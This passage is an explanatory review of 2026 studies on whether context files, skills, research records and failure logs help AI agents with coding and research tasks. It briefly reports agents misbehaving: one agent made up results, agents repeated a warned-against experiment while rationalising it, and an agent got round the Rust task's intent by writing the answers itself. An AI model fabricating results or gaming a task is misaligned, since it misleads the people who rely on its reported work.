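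In one task, the agent had to set up a system that finds passages relevant to a user's question by turning the question and passages into lists of numbers and comparing them. This project puts each question into a template first, so the passages need the same template, but the agent left it out. It also failed to register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the program look it up, so those parts would have switched to a default model without reporting an error. The agent's code ran normally but failed every test.

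The agent had not looked for either rule, and its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a gap. A search tool is little help when an agent doesn't know what to search for. A developer could have stated both rules in a few lines of a context file, which tells an agent how to work in a given project. Jiang and colleagues consider it impractical to ask developers to write out every such rule, because developers have usually absorbed the rules over years of work.

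The agent had access to the whole project and could have found the template by reading the code that handles questions. A more careful model might do so, but in the same setup the newer GPT-5.5 passed 16.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the original agent, which used DeepSeek-V3.2. Models have improved since then, and the study doesn't show whether today's would notice more.

Jiang and colleagues got better results by letting the agent practise. They hid the code of existing functions, asked the agent to write its own versions, and ran both on the same inputs. When the outputs differed, the agent saw the difference and tried again, for up to three rounds. If it still failed, they showed it the original code. It then wrote a note about what it had missed, with the evidence, and the software displayed the note whenever the agent later opened related code.

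Practice raised the pass rate from 19.1% to 32.1%. When the agent made its notes from reading the code without practising, the rate was 27.5%. GPT-5.5 gained more from practice, reaching 42.7%. Two engineers reviewed 75 of the notes and rated their truthfulness 4.3 out of 5 on average.

An agent can therefore learn unwritten rules without a developer's help, though the original agent still failed about two thirds of the tasks. But an agent learning this way needs correct answers to practise against, which the project's own working code provided in this study. PaperRepro had published scores to aim for, and Claude could check its proofs in Lean. Research on a new question often has no comparable way to check results.

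### What no model can infer

However capable a model becomes, it can infer only what has left evidence. A good model could probably have guessed the ByteDance group's technical reason for keeping the lower limit on ε at 0.2. But if the group had kept the limit because computing time was running out, the code would look the same. The model would probably still give the technical reason, and a reader would have no cause to doubt it.

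Unpublished failures present a similar problem. If the literature doesn't mention an idea, perhaps nobody has tried it, or five groups tried it and gave up. It hardly matters if an agent repeats a failed experiment that takes ten minutes. But if the experiment takes a month on a large cluster, the agent may never get to run it, or may spend the project's whole budget on a result another group already has.

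Models also can't reliably infer a researcher's goals from their work. Two people may run the same experiments on a small model, one because she wants it to work on cheap phones and the other because she wants to understand how it reasons. If a change makes the model faster but harder to interpret, the first researcher will want to keep it and the second won't. An assistant could ask, which may be easier than reading any record, but only if it recognises that it needs to and the researcher is available to answer.

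## Which written guidance improves a model's work

When the researcher isn't available, an assistant has to rely on what someone has written down. Three groups have each tested one kind of document by giving agents the same tasks with and without it. Context files made little difference to coding agents, skills raised success rates by about 16 percentage points, and the ARA format raised accuracy on questions about research projects by 21. The documents differed in how much information they contained that the agents couldn't easily find elsewhere, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

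### Context files in coding projects

More than 60,000 public code projects contain a context file, and companies that make coding agents recommend them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. It used 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file. Each task came from a real change to the project. The agent received the code from before the change and a description of the bug or missing feature, and succeeded if its version passed a set of tests. The study also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of issues from popular projects, which had no context files.

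Four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, attempted every task once without a context file and once with a model-written file. They also attempted the 138 tasks once with the developers' own file.

| Context file | Average success, 138 tasks | Average success, 300 SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 48.8% |
| Written by a model | 57.8% | 48.3% |
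| Written by the developers | 62.0% | No such files |

Neither the developers' files nor the model-written ones changed the success rate significantly compared with having no file, but the 4.2-point difference between the two kinds was significant. Both kinds made the agents take more steps. Model-written files raised the cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the other tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

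The developers' files may still have helped a little. Their 2.4-point gain has a p-value of 0.21, which implies a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a second study with two agents, makes the general point that an ordinary significance test cannot confirm that an effect is absent. It also describes a study with Claude agents that found no significant effect on correctness, and another with Codex agents that reported that context files saved time and tokens. The evidence on time and token use is therefore mixed.

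Gloaguen and colleagues looked through the agents' logs for an explanation. Most context files include an overview of the project's layout, so they counted how many steps an agent took to reach a file that the real fix had changed. The overviews did not noticeably reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini became slower because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its context.

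Agents did follow specific instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. When the group removed the section on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the 138 tasks and by 16% on SWE-bench, with no significant change in success.

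In another test, the group deleted all of the projects' documentation except the context file. Model-written files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A model can therefore write a useful description of a project, but an agent that can read the original documents gains little from it.

Pass rates don't measure some of the benefits developers may want from a context file, such as getting an agent to follow the team's naming rules. The task descriptions were also detailed, with exact specifications for new features, so a context file had less to add. And all the projects used Python, which models handle very well.

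Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's documentation doesn't already cover. The template rule that Jiang and colleagues' agent broke without noticing is a good candidate for inclusion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review, counts both Gloaguen's and Khatri's studies as null or conflicting results. It advises measuring context files and maintaining them like configuration. Its author admits that the introduction to their own skill library gave three inconsistent counts.

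### Skills for specialised work

Skills did much better than context files in *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether packaged instructions help agents with specialised tasks. *SkillsBench* ran seven combinations of model and agent software on 84 tasks in 11 fields, and a program checked each result. The agents worked without skills, then with skills that people had written for that kind of task. Five of the seven combinations also tried writing their own skills before starting.

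The human-written skills, which the team calls curated, raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. The gain was only 4.5 points in software engineering and 6.0 in mathematics, but 41.9 in manufacturing and 51.9 in healthcare. The team attributes these differences to models seeing less of some fields' specialised procedures in training. Results also varied a lot between tasks, and on 16 of the 84, models did worse with the skills than without them.

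One task is to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III probability distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard choice, and included the function calls for fitting it. Agents with the skill succeeded 68.5% of the time. The method is well known, so the models had very likely read about it in training. The skill added the instruction to use it for this task, which a hydrologist would know to do without thinking.

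*SkillsBench Review*, a critique of this first version in a newsletter on AI evaluation, points out that the healthcare figure comes from two tasks and the manufacturing figure from three. In every case the reviewers examined, the task's author had also written the skill. A skill for analysing hedge funds, for example, included a script for comparing the two quarters the task asked about. The script didn't give away the answer, but few people looking for a skill would find one that fitted their problem so closely. The reviewers therefore suspect that 16.2 points is an upper bound, and suggest having different people write the task and the skill.

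They add that requiring automatic checking excludes tasks without a single correct answer, such as judging whether a contract clause is enforceable. This requirement would also exclude much of research, including choosing which experiment to run next.

The team's choice of tasks also inflates the average gain. Reviewers tried each proposed task with and without skills, and rejected it if they found no measurable difference. This makes sense for a test meant to compare skills, but it makes the average gain a poor guide to what a typical skill would do for a typical task.

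In a later version of the benchmark, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. The average gain was almost the same, at 16.6 points, but the differences between fields were much smaller. The team had regrouped the tasks into eight fields, which no longer included healthcare. Natural science gained the most, 28.8 points over 14 tasks. Software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics 9.7. The gain also depended on the agent software. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code but 11.1 in the open-source OpenHands.

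### Long skills and harmful ones

In the later version, tasks with short skills gained 19.0 points, tasks with medium-length skills gained 21.5, and tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained about half as much as tasks with two or three. These comparisons are weaker than they look because only five tasks had the longest skills, and nobody wrote a short and a long skill for the same task, so differences between the tasks may explain the results. In the context-file study, length had no clear effect on success.

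SkillsBench also examines runs from the ten tasks where skills helped most. Those skills included scripts with tested default settings, named the right data source and its quirks, or gave the exact file format that the checking program required. An agent could not easily have guessed these details. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting correct answers properly, which matters less to a human colleague, who can read any sensible layout.

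Thirteen of the 87 tasks went worse with skills, by up to 7.4 points. In some, the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have worked. In others, it replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen itself, or directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. The team thinks the skill writers had described one correct procedure without saying when to use it or what to do if it was too elaborate for the task.

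Machine-learning advice can go wrong in the same way. If agents read a note that recommends raising the upper limit on ε to 0.28 without conditions, they may do so in a project where the model's answers are already varied enough. Half a sentence would be enough to explain that the change is for runs whose answers become too similar.

### When models write their own guidance

In the first version of SkillsBench, skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 1.3 points on average, and the paper concluded that models cannot reliably write the procedural knowledge that helps them. In the later version, self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points on the three combinations tested, while curated skills raised it by at least 18.2 points on the same three.

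The later audit makes that conclusion less certain. One session wrote the skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then tried the task with the skill available. In 10 of the 12 runs the team examined with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second session never opened or mentioned the skill, so the skill's quality could not have mattered. In another case, writing the skill used up the time needed for the task.

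A few skills presented errors as fact. One stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres and supplied a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without questioning it and reported a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against this exact assumption. The mistake may have been more reasonable than it sounds, because the team later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre interpretation as well.

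The usefulness of a model's notes probably depends more on whether it learned something before writing them than on how well it writes. PaperRepro's agent and Jiang and colleagues' agent wrote useful notes after practising against correct results. The SkillsBench agents, however, wrote down what they already believed, and nothing corrected them before they used the notes.

The compiler that builds ARAs from papers is also a model. It did not need to practise, because its sources contained information that the agents reading the paper and code had not seen.

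### Finding the right skill

A person had already chosen the relevant skills for every SkillsBench task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed this help in stages, using 84 of the tasks and 34,198 skills collected from public projects. In the easiest condition, they told the agent to load the curated skills. In the next, they made the skills available but let the agent decide whether to open them. The agent then had to search the whole collection, first with the curated skills included and then without them.

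| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to load the curated skills | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills available | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Search, with curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search, without curated skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

For Claude, the benefit fell from 20.0 points to 3.0. The other two models did slightly worse than with no skills, apparently because they followed unhelpful instructions. Search was part of the problem, since the best method put only about two thirds of the right skills in its first five results. But Claude also often failed to load good skills it already had. It loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when they were the only ones available, and in 31% when the researchers mixed in irrelevant ones.

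SkillsBench concludes from its later runs that finding skills is usually not the main difficulty. Those runs used newer models, and the agents never had to search a large collection, so both findings may be right. For a research group, this means a good note in a crowded folder may not help unless its title and first line make clear when an agent needs it.

Liu, Ji and colleagues also let the agent rewrite the skills it had found. The agent read the task, tried to solve it, judged which skills had helped, and combined the useful parts. This raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but the rate fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.9%, when it didn't. Rewriting seems to bring out information already in the skills without adding what is missing. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempt at the task. Kimi's success rate fell from 33.5%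 to 26.7% after rewriting, probably because it misjudged which skills were useful.

A large public collection of skills can help a little even with tasks it wasn't written for. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents that nobody had written skills for, Claude's success rate rose from 57.7% without skills to 61.4% with skills it found in the collection and 65.5% with rewritten ones.

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to scientific research and is still under way. It has four tasks from working researchers in materials science and biology, each with the skill that the researcher uses for it. In one, the agent has to identify a crystal from its X-ray scattering pattern. Eleven models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, will attempt the tasks with no skill, with the right skill supplied, and with a library of skills to choose from. This design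 separates the effect of a skill's content from the difficulty of finding the right skill. Dong and colleagues will also run every condition with and without the agent's memory of earlier successes, because an agent that remembers how it solved a problem may no longer need the skill. They had no results as of November 2026, and four tasks are too few to settle much.

### An ARA against a paper and its code

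Liu and colleagues, who designed the ARA, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions with 93.7% accuracy from the ARA and 72.4% from the material a reader normally gets. It answered 450 questions from each kind of source, starting afresh every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers. For the 23 papers in PaperBench, the ordinary material was the PDF and, for 15 of them, the public code. The study also used seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering problems that a program scores. These tasks have no papers, so a model wrote a paper-style account of each official solution, and Sonnet received this account with the solution's code.

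The two sides had different information. The compiler had built the PaperBench ARAs from the paper, the code and the experts' checklists of what someone needs to reproduce the work, which include settings the papers leave out. For RE-Bench, it had also used records of earlier agents' attempts. To see how much this matters, one can calculate each question type's contribution to the overall gap of 21.3 points by multiplying the gap for that type by its share of the 450 questions. The 115 questions about configuration details, for example, had a gap of 24.8 points, so they contribute 24.8 × 115/450, or 6.3 points.

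| Type of question | Number | ARA | Ordinary material | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the paper (PaperBench) | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% | 3.5 points |
| Answerable from the write-up (RE-Bench) | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% | 6.3 points |
| Configuration details (PaperBench) | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% | 6.3 points |
| Past failures (RE-Bench) | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% | 5.1 points |

The ordinary material had no record of past failures, so the 5.1 points in the last row come from missing information. Much of the 6.3 points for configuration details probably comes from that too, although an agent could find some of the settings in the code. Together these two types account for 11.4 points, a little over half of the gap.

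The first two rows contribute the other 9.9 points. In principle, the ordinary material contained the answers to these questions, but the agents using it got only about half of the RE-Bench ones right. The write-ups may have lacked detail. Liu and colleagues also drew some of the questions from the ARAs, to balance those drawn from the papers, so a few may have been about things the write-ups barely covered.

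The 230 PaperBench questions are the best test of the format itself, because both agents had a published paper that contained the answers. On these questions, the agent with the ARA scored 6.9 points higher and used 12% fewer tokens. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the headline gap.

The reproduction test used the 15 papers with public code. For each paper, one agent had the ARA and another had the paper and code, and both attempted ten tasks of increasing difficulty. The instructions left out the expected results. A second model, which was not told which source the agent had used, judged the work against 1,743 requirements. With harder tasks weighted more heavily, the ARA agents met 64.4% of the requirements and the others met 57.4%. The ARA agents' lead grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones.

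These requirements came from the same experts' checklists that had helped to build the ARAs, so the model that wrote the ARAs had access to the criteria the judge would use. The ARA agents also had settings from the checklists that the other agents had to find or guess. The test therefore shows that a record containing what experts consider necessary helps an agent reproduce a paper, but it doesn't show that the ARA format is better than a plain list of the same details.

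The lead is also uncertain. The ARA agents did better on eight papers, worse on two and about the same on five. If the two sources were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about one time in nine among ten papers with a clear winner. On one paper, the agent with the original code struggled with its software environment and made only three training attempts before its budget ran out, while the ARA agent rewrote the method in another framework and trained 17 models. On another, the ARA agent lost because it made up results.

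A fairer comparison would give the second agent the paper, the code, and the checklists and failure records as ordinary text. Any remaining difference would then come from how the ARA organises the information.

### Why the results differ

All three studies suggest that a document helps when it contains something the agent needs and would not find or think of by itself. Context files mostly repeated what was already in the project, and became more useful when the researchers deleted the other documentation. Curated skills supplied procedures and small details that agents had failed to work out. The ARA led by the most on questions whose answers the other agent did not have, or had only in part.

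The studies also chose their tasks differently. Gloaguen and colleagues used real code changes, whether or not the context file was relevant to them. The SkillsBench team matched each task with a suitable skill and rejected tasks where skills made no difference. Skills raised scores on their software tasks by 4.5 points in the first version and 11.6 in the second, while the developers' context files raised scores by 2.4 points, with a wide margin of error. For similar kinds of work, the first two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest.

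For an agent repeating the ByteDance group's training run, a page explaining GRPO would be like a project overview, since the agent already knows the algorithm or can read about it. A line giving the upper limit of 0.28 and the symptom it treats would probably help much more. If the page also told the agent to run a full set of checks after every change, the agent would probably do so, which would raise the bill even if the checks found nothing.

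These tests have mostly measured whether an agent can finish a defined task with a checkable result. They provide much less evidence on whether notes help an agent choose a better question or interpret a surprising result. The tested models are also some months older than the newest ones, which may already have more of the knowledge the skills contained.

### Learning facts from documents in training

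An agent can use a setting that appears once in its context, but a model is much less likely to learn a fact from a single sentence in its training data. Training on that sentence has to change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the model can use the fact even when a question is worded differently from the sentence.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching facts to small Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained some models on the same sentence repeated in two formats, and others on restatements, questions with answers, and statements of what the fact implies. They then asked new questions about the facts and graded the answers both strictly and leniently.

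Models trained on repeated sentences scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. Their answers were often roughly right but not exact. For models trained on varied examples, the difference was only 3 or 4 points. A model that had partly learned the fact about ε might say that the upper limit should be somewhat higher than usual, which is true but too vague to use when configuring a training run.

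*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li that points the same way. They found that a model can use knowledge generally only after seeing it paraphrased and presented in different ways during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Five versions were enough in their experiments. The 2026 study used many more, to imitate the way facts appear on the web. The facts were invented, and a model wrote 200 to 300 short texts about each subject in each language, including blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies. The texts averaged about 20 tokens, so 300 of them come to about 6,000 tokens, roughly the length of one long article.

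A researcher does not have to write all these versions. *PASTA* (2026) describes a way to update a model with recent news. Another model paraphrases each article several times and writes questions and answers about it, and the first model then trains on the results. A developer could do the same with a laboratory's notes if the notes are clear enough to paraphrase without introducing mistakes, but the researcher usually can't tell whether any developer will.

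Widely used findings get this variety without anyone planning it. For example, the ByteDance group's change to ε now appears in the code of several frameworks as well as in the original paper, so the training data for later models probably includes it in several forms. Notes on failed runs rarely appear in such varied forms.

Most of this evidence concerns simple facts, such as details about an invented subject or events in the news. Research lessons often hold only under certain conditions, since a change that helps one training run may harm another. Training on many paraphrases of such a lesson might teach a model to repeat the advice without learning when it applies. Some SkillsBench skills had a similar gap, describing a procedure but not its limits. For paraphrasing to help, the original note and every paraphrase of it probably have to state the condition.

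## Whether records of dead ends help or mislead

A dead end is a route that somebody tried or seriously considered and then abandoned. Leaving a condition out of the record can do a lot of harm. Suppose a group notes that a training method doesn't work, but has only tried it on a small model. An agent that reads the note avoids repeating the experiment, but may also never try the method on a large model, where it would have worked. Supporters of failure records argue that they prevent needless repetition, while sceptics worry that they stop people from retrying ideas, especially since newer models can often do things that older ones couldn't.

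### What failures cost

Journals publish few failures, so models learn about few of them in training. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds. The model's choices of conditions for making new compounds worked better than those of experienced chemists. Failures therefore contain useful information, but that model learned from many of them, and an agent reading a project's notes may find only one.

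*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* adds that agents can write up failures automatically and with little effort. They may also need these write-ups more than people do, because agents that run on similar models and read the same papers are likely to have the same ideas. But an institution that paid for an expensive negative result gets nothing for sharing it, and software can't easily determine whether two attempts were really the same.

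Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs, which cost $63,483 in total. Runs that fell short of the reference score made up only 31.6% of the set but accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Liu and colleagues sometimes call them all RE-Bench runs, but the data cover 228 tasks from three collections. On RE-Bench, whose tasks are most like research, 73.4% of runs fell short, compared with 0.7% in the collection with the most clearly defined tasks. Failures are therefore concentrated in hard tasks, which tend to cost more to attempt anyway.

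The token figures are rougher. The average failed run used 8.6 times as many tokens as the average successful one, which would give failed runs about 80% of all tokens, but the paper reports 59.2%. It also doesn't show how many tokens went to repeating earlier failures. Runs that made no measurable progress used 44.8% of the tokens, but many of those runs may have been exploring something new.

### Five tasks with and without a failure record

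Liu and colleagues used five RE-Bench tasks to test whether failure records save any of this work. For each task, two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents started from the official solution and had up to eight hours and $50 each to beat its score. One agent had the official code and a paper-style description of it. The other had an ARA with the same information and a record of what agents had tried in 18 to 22 earlier runs.

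| Task | What the failure record contributed | Agent that finished ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve 165 programming problems in Rust | An idea that the other agent took over six hours to find | With the record |
| Train the old model GPT-2 XL as a chatbot | A filter for nonsense answers | With the record |
| Repair GPT-2 XL after someone scrambled its word table | A warning about a method that the other agent tried twice | With the record |
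| Speed up a calculation on a graphics chip | A working design, and a first score after 11 minutes instead of 37 | Without the record |
| Train a model to fill in missing words without some standard components | A list of alternative designs, none of which beat the simple one | Without the record |

The agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. This was clearest on the Rust task, where the official solution solves 21 of the 165 problems. One earlier agent had solved about 16 by storing answers it had written itself instead of asking GPT-3.5 for them. Despite the lower score, the record listed this approach as a promising direction and further prompt tuning as a dead end.

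Within ten minutes, the agent with the record was planning to write the answers itself, and after four and a half hours it had solved 78 problems. The agent without the record tuned prompts and got stuck at 39. It found the same idea only after more than six hours, and then reached 68. Writing the answers in advance arguably defeats the purpose of the task, but the record saved hours.

On the scrambled word table, the two agents had almost the same score after three hours. After 19 minutes, the agent without the record tried to work out the original order and saw that it had failed. It tried again five and a half hours later, apparently having forgotten the first attempt. The other agent had a warning about such methods and never tried them.

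On the two tasks it lost, the agent with the record stuck to the record's ideas. On the graphics-chip task, it spent hours on a recommended design. The other agent noticed that the inputs were whole numbers between −10 and 9, so each would fit in 8 bits instead of 32. With one further change, this cut the data passing through memory from about 2 GB to 0.5 GB. The agent with the record considered 8-bit numbers once but never tried them. On the missing-word task, it built and trained one suggested design after another, while the other agent improved a single design for the full eight hours.

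Liu and colleagues also ran these two tasks with the older Sonnet 4.5, and the record helped it. Lower scores are better on both tasks. With the record, Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.64 to 0.27 on the graphics-chip task and from 1.03 to 0.73 on the missing-word task. The newer Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the record on the missing-word task, scoring 1.02 with it and 0.69 without it. Liu and colleagues think a ranked list of ideas helped the older model because it could not have invented something like the 8-bit trick itself. The list came from earlier models' runs and was partly out of date for the newer model. They suggest marking each entry with the kind of model that produced it, so that a later model can discount it.

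Each of these results comes from one run per agent, so the three-to-two split in final scores could easily be luck. The early lead is better evidence, because the same agent would lead on all five tasks by chance only one time in 32.

The agent lost both times because it followed suggestions about what to do. The record hadn't ruled out the winning move in either case, and it didn't mention the 8-bit trick at all. The test therefore doesn't quite show what sceptics fear, but it suggests that a list of promising ideas may need as much caution as a list of failed ones.

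The record also gave a false impression of what earlier agents had achieved. To keep the comparison fair, Liu and colleagues had removed every earlier attempt that beat the official score, and some agents concluded that no earlier run had beaten it. This was apparently untrue on the missing-word task, where one design had beaten the score according to another entry. Readers of a failure record need to know whether anyone has removed the successes.

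### Records that an agent must accept or reject

An agent is less likely to ignore a recorded failure, or obey it blindly, if it has to explain its choice. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, builds this requirement into a shared memory. When an attempt fails, a separate curator agent studies its code and output and writes a short record. Wang separates the two roles because an agent that has just failed may describe its attempt as a near miss. The curator has to classify the failure using fixed lists, including whether it applies to one case, to certain conditions or in general. It also explains the cause and recommends an alternative. Before its next experiment, the research agent has to mark each record as adopted or rejected and justify the choice.

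Wang first tested the records on 38 scientific programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the agent had | Tasks solved | Typical tokens per task, including earlier attempts and curation |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12 | Not given |
| A second attempt with no record | 12 | Not given |
| A second attempt with one record | 14 | 53,000 |
| Three attempts, seeing the earlier code and errors | 17 | 56,000 |
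| A further attempt, with one record of three failures | 18 | 101,000 |

A record of one failure helped a little, while trying again without one didn't. With a record of three failures, the agent solved one more task than it did with the raw code and errors, but it also had an extra attempt. The record was shorter than the raw material, at 795 tokens against 1,109, but producing it nearly doubled the total cost. That could still be worthwhile if many agents use the same record.

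In one task, a good record helped where raw error messages had not. The agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three versions of a neural network, and each ran out of time. The error messages only prompted it to adjust the network. The curator recognised that all three versions needed more computing than an ordinary processor could do in the time allowed, and recommended a simple linear regression. The next agent used one and passed.

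Wang's second test used equations for interacting waves, which are hard to simulate. Agents running Sonnet 4.5 first built up 58 records, 43 of them about failures, then tried three new problems. They solved none without records, one with only records of successes, and all three with only records of failures. Wang explains this by saying a method that works on one set of equations often fails on a related one, so it helps to know where it failed.

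However, the records of failures also contained solutions. In one problem, the agent took a value for a smoothing term from such a record, noting that the value had already worked on exactly the same starting conditions. This shows the benefit of recording a failure together with its remedy, but it is weaker evidence of what a warning alone would do.

The records were less reliable on a different system of wave equations. Agents solved none of four problems without records, two with the records from the first system, and three with records made for the new one. On one problem, the first system's records led the agent to a type of method that had smoothed the waves in the first system but had the opposite effect in the second. With both sets, agents still solved three and failed the one problem that only the first system's records had helped with. These are single results on a few problems,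 but they suggest that a record should identify the system it came from and that more records don't always help.

### Failures that agents repeat anyway

Agents don't always obey a plain warning. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. One project's file of instructions and findings included a warning not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again, because it causes overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Agents still tested 100 epochs at least six times across several runs, and it failed each time. They justified such repeats by reasoning that "this time the context is different."

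Another project lost about five experiments to repeating failures already on record, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Chandran and colleagues blame limited context, no lasting memory of negative results, and the models' tendency to rationalise. Better storage reduced the repeats but didn't stop them.

The agents' excuse may have had some merit. The first project moved to a much larger dataset partway through, and a model usually overfits less when it has more data. Chandran and colleagues don't say which repeats came after the change. The warning, as they quote it, didn't include the size of the dataset, so an agent couldn't have used it to check whether the context was different.

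They recommend matching the safeguard to the cost of an experiment. In the expensive project, a second agent checked and rewrote the code before every run, and it corrected 14 faults the first time they used it. In the other project, where an experiment cost a few dollars, the software undid any change that made things worse. A group could treat failure records the same way, blocking an expensive repeat of a failed experiment until somebody has reviewed it and letting cheap repeats go ahead.

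Some systems warn agents more strongly against retrying something each time it fails. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) does this for groups of agents that search the web by keeping a count of each failure. This makes sense for a web page that never opens. In research, however, ten failures may provide little more evidence than one if the same model made the same coding mistake each time.

Agents can also remember a failure without understanding it. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents play puzzle games in which an early move can make a level impossible without warning. Agents that reached such a position mostly mistook rejected moves for missed clicks. When told that the position was lost, they restarted, but most ended up in another dead end, whether or not they had a memory of the failed attempt. Puzzles are very different from research, but an agent that misdiagnoses a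 training run could write an equally useless note about it.

A lesson can make a mistake more likely. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, examined 2,785 lessons that agents had drawn from simulated household tasks. For each lesson, they compared the probabilities of the agent's possible actions at the original decision with and without the lesson. Most lessons hardly changed the probabilities, and some lessons about a bad action made the agent more likely to choose it. Keeping only the lessons that pushed the agent in the intended direction improved its results on new tasks. A research group could run a similar check on an important warning by giving an agent the original situation and seeing what it proposes.

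### Lessons linked to their evidence

The warning about 100 epochs gave a conclusion without its evidence. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested WikiTrace, a system that lets an agent look up the evidence behind a lesson. WikiTrace stores each lesson with links to a summary of the run it came from and to the complete log. It instructs the agent to follow the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

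Across eight sets of tasks, the average score rose from 79.5 with no memory to 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both the lessons and the links. The links made each task about 17% more expensive. The tasks were household chores, simple science experiments and crafting in simulated worlds, and office and shop work using software tools, so none of them was real research.

Lee and colleagues also compared lessons from successful and failed runs on the crafting and science tasks. Agents did better with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and best with both. But lessons from failures also most often caused agents to fail tasks that they usually solve without memory. Without links, agents failed 9.3% of such tasks in crafting and 9.4% in science. The links reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

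The lessons did not cause all of those regressions, because agents' results vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. They therefore examined 355 failures that occurred with various kinds of memory, on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A model acting as judge attributed 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed. Most often the lesson was wrong. In the other cases, the agent had misunderstood a correct lesson or applied it to the wrong situation.

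It is easy to draw the wrong lesson from a failed run because the log doesn't show which step caused the failure. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent with only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed. An agent that also had links to the logs opened the log of the successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task.

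Agents opened the logs in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. The advantage over lessons alone was largest when agents opened them after something had gone wrong. A link lets the agent check the log, but the agent may still draw the wrong conclusion if the log doesn't contain the cause of a failure.

### When a retry is worth the money

A recorded failure can be worth retrying even if the record is probably right. Suppose an earlier team tried a training method and concluded that it doesn't work. Trying it again would cost $500, and success would be worth $20,000. If the record is 95% likely to be right, a retry has a 5% chance of success, so the expected gain is $1,000, twice the cost. If the record is 99% likely to be right, the expected gain is $200, and the retry loses $300 on average. The retry would break even if the record were 97.5% likely to be right.

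An agent can't choose between 95% and 99% if the record contains only the words "did not work". It could make a sensible estimate if it knew details such as how many runs the team did, which settings it varied and whether anyone checked the code. A single run with default settings leaves much more room for doubt than 12 runs across a range of settings.

The gain from knowing the grounds for each recorded failure can be large. Suppose a group has 100 records of failed ideas, and 97.5% of them are right on average. Retrying every idea would cost $50,000 and bring in $50,000. Suppose the logs also show that 20 of the failures rest on a single hurried run, and that 10% of those records are wrong. Retrying only these 20 would cost $10,000 and recover two good ideas on average, worth $40,000 in total.

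The calculation assumes that a sound idea will work on the first retry. If it would work only half the time, the balance point drops to 95%, because each retry is half as likely to succeed. For work as delicate as the Glasgow physicists' sapphire measurement, one more failure would hardly change the odds that the idea is sound, so a retry is worth planning only if the group can make a series of attempts.

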